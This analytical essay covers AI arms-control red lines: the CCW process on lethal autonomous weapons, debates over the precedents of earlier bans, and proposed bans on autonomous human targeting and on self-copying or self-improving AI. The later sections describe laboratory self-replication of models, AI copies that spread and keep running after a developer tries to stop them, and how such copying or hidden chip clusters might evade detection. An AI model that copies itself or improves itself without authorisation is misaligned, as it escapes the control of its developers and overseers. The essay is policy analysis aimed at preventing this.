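CCW members held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before setting up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, whereas the 1995 conference settled the laser protocol in four half-day sessions.

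The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The report requires human judgement and control over autonomous weapons. Russia wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

Support for a treaty was broad by then. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. In June the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged governments to use the November review conference to start work on a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so.

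The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets. On Friday a new text proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

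Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) describes the same outcome. States will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not promised that it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

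Løvold blames the consensus rule, which gives Russia and the United States a veto. The same rule applied in 1995 but did not prevent the laser protocol. The United States, then the main opponent, changed its mind shortly before the conference, partly because it did not want its own soldiers to face the lasers. Cheap autonomous drones could threaten rich armies in a similar way, but so far neither Russia nor the United States has drawn that conclusion. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* attributes their opposition, and China's, to a belief that security depends on military superiority.

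The outcome also weakens Renic's view that a ban is easiest to win when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent. As autonomous weapons came closer to use, more governments wanted a treaty, but those developing the most advanced weapons continued to resist one. France, Germany and Italy acted similarly over aircraft in 1907. Supporters can still negotiate outside the CCW, as they did over landmines, and Løvold thinks they will have to. The resulting treaty would probably not include Russia or the United States.

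### The case against the analogy

Autonomous weapons are military technologies, like the laser weapons and orbiting bombs covered by earlier bans, but most AI is not. Companies develop general-purpose models that can write software, tutor students or help design drugs, and the knowledge used to design a drug can also help someone make a poison. Banning such a model would mean giving up all its uses, but a ban on only the harmful uses is hard to check by examining the model.

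The economic stakes are also higher for AI. Nobody was making money from bombs in orbit or weaponised hurricanes when treaties banned them in 1967 and 1977, whereas more than a billion people already use AI and many businesses depend on it. Private firms build the leading systems, so a government that joined a treaty would have to restrain companies it counts on for economic growth and military strength. R Street, a free-market American think tank, argues that bans and pauses are futile because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing.

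James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the think tank CEPA, is sceptical for more specific reasons. He discusses proposals to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, but his conditions for successful talks apply to any AI agreement. He argues that governments must agree on the danger and on the need to act. The talks should involve few countries, because each additional one makes agreement harder, and the leaders of the major nuclear powers must want a result. Lewis thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He also warns that China might negotiate only to slow American progress, since in earlier arms talks it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

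Lewis traces the Cold War agreements to shared fear, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. This explanation fits the ban on orbiting weapons, which the superpowers accepted in principle a year later, but not the Antarctic Treaty, which came before the crisis, or the laser protocol, which needed no crisis. Shared fear helps most when governments have to give up something they value. They would probably have to do so with advanced AI, so shared fear may matter more for AI than it did for most preemptive bans.

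The precedents also give mixed support to his preference for small groups. The radiological weapons treaty stalled once the superpowers brought their draft to a larger committee, but dozens of states agreed on the laser protocol by consensus. The number of countries seems to matter less than whether any of them can use the talks to pursue a different dispute.

### What supporters of red lines reply

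The best reply to the sceptics is that a ban can cover one use of AI without restricting the rest. States kept their rockets when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and their laser rangefinders when they banned blinding lasers. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty, but it shows that the two leading AI powers can agree on a narrow limit. However, neither had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so the statement required them to give up very little.

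Supporters also argue that rivals have cooperated against shared dangers before. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Time, 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* adds that public fear of nuclear catastrophe built support for arms control, and that concern about military AI might do the same. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, a less reassuring example because the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

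Some of the people building AI are asking for help, an advantage that most of the earlier technologies lacked. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats warnings from the heads of technology companies as a reason for urgent international legal work. The manufacturer of the American laser rifle, by contrast, wanted more orders rather than a treaty. The closest parallel is the gene therapy industry's call in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. However, those companies did not do heritable editing themselves, whereas AI companies would have to accept limits on their main business.

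Other supporters have drafted treaties to try to show that one is workable. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence. Its preamble cites earlier arms control and nonproliferation agreements as precedents and acknowledges that the treaty's stability would depend on verification. The draft agreement of November 2025 takes a similar approach, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and relying on tracking AI chips.

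The most advanced chips compare well with nuclear material. They are expensive physical objects that only a few factories can make, so inspectors might count them much as they count enriched uranium. But the treaties with strong inspection systems dealt with weapons that states had already built and often used. Drafters of AI red lines can borrow tested methods for checking compliance from these treaties, but the treaties are not evidence that governments would accept such intrusive checks to prevent something that does not exist yet. Most of the preemptive bans had no inspectors because there was so little to hide.

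### Weapons that select human targets

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines included lethal autonomous weapons among their examples of red lines when they launched the call, SpaceWar reported. A narrow version would forbid a weapon from attacking a person unless a human had chosen that target.

Such a ban would still be preemptive, though only just. Activists quoted by ABC News say armies have already used drones that strike on their own in a few conflict zones, but not widely. Explosive bullets were at about this stage in 1868. If governments take until 2028 to produce a text and several more years to ratify it, the ban may no longer be preemptive.

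The rule would restrict armies, but less than a ban on all autonomous weapons would. Ships could keep their automatic guns, and air forces could keep missiles that home in on radar stations, because these weapons attack objects rather than people. Armies would also have partial substitutes for the banned weapons. An operator can pick out an enemy on a screen and let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, or can control the drone through a long optical fibre, which nobody can jam. Both methods are in use in Ukraine, but neither would let an army send hundreds of drones to hunt infantry far beyond its own lines, which is the capability a government might most want to keep.

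Vehicles would cause disputes. A drone that selects a truck by its shape is aiming at an object, but it will probably kill the driver. If the rule covered trucks, it would restrict many anti-tank weapons and lose support. If it did not, an army could kill large numbers of people in vehicles without breaking it.

A breach of a ban on autonomous weapons would be very difficult to detect. An inspector could examine a laser rifle and measure what its beam would do to an eye. But a drone might wait for a person's approval or act alone depending on a software setting that its crew could change in minutes. The wreckage would seldom show which setting had been used. Even a drone that kept attacking through heavy jamming might only be finishing an attack that a person had started. The best evidence would be the operator's own records, which the accused government would control.

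The proposed text looks most like the laser protocol, but the politics look more like those of aerial bombing in 1907. Navies abandoned the old rule that submarines must let a merchant crew reach safety because obeying it left their submarines exposed. Armies might abandon a requirement for human approval for a similar reason, since it would make drones depend on a communications link that the enemy is trying to cut. They would be more likely to keep the requirement if engineers made those links harder to jam.

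### Systems that copy or improve themselves

The campaign also proposes a red line against AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Copying and improving are different enough that a treaty would have to treat them separately.

Some AI models can already copy themselves in a laboratory. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that they had given two freely available models the necessary software and told them to replicate. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The copying was arguably authorised, because the researchers had asked for it. It is too late for a ban to prevent the ability from existing, but a ban could aim to prevent a system from spreading to other people's computers and running there after its developer had tried to stop it.

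A ban on any use of AI in AI research would come late, since companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A ban on AI improving AI without human direction might still come early enough. Much would depend on what counts as "significantly", and diplomats have no agreed measure for that.

Governments would lose little by banning unauthorised copying, because no company or army wants to lose control of its own system. An intelligence agency might want a program that spreads through an enemy's network, but it would have authorised that. Governments could lose much more by giving up automated improvement, because a company or country whose systems did most of their own research might pull far ahead. Its rivals would fear being left behind even if they thought the method was dangerous.

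The word "authorisation" makes the ban easier to comply with but weaker. A company could approve every future improvement in advance with one general instruction, then let the system run for months. The words "sole object" left a similar loophole in the 1899 declaration on gas shells. Drafters could close the gap by requiring a named person to approve each new version after testing it. Companies would object that this slowed them down, and those that complied would be delayed the most.

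Satellites could not detect the copying of an AI model. A large model fits on a few storage drives, and companies routinely copy their models onto thousands of chips to serve customers, so an unauthorised copy would be hard to find even in the company's own records. Training a powerful new model is easier to detect because it requires a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.

The November 2025 draft relies on this difference. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require governments to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training usually achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. The time that 16 of them would need to reach the limit is therefore:

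10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Someone hiding a small group of chips would thus make slow progress. But outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times the proposed limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The draft would ban superintelligence before it exists, but it would also stop work that companies have done for years, so governments would have to give up much more than in any of the earlier bans. The limit would also become less effective over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. AI systems that improved themselves might find such methods quickly.

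To check whether a human had authorised what the chips in a data centre were doing, inspectors would need to see inside it, because counting the chips would not show this. Once inside, they might also learn commercial and military secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will refuse such inspections if the secrets are valuable enough. A device that measured how chips were being used without revealing the model might solve the problem, as a sensor at a missile factory solved a similar one under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the device would have to work even though the chips' owner would have a strong incentive to falsify its readings.

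The ban on heritable genome editing is the closest precedent for an AI red line. In both cases, private companies and individual researchers are the most likely violators, so enforcement would depend largely on national law and on colleagues reporting violations. Both rules also have to separate permitted research from a forbidden next step, and both come under more pressure as the technology becomes more reliable. The editing ban has had only one known breach, which is encouraging. But He Jiankui, who committed it, needed a clinic and willing parents for each edited child, and his project ended when the authorities stopped him. An AI system that could copy itself would need only access to more computers, and its copies might keep running after the authorities stopped its developer.
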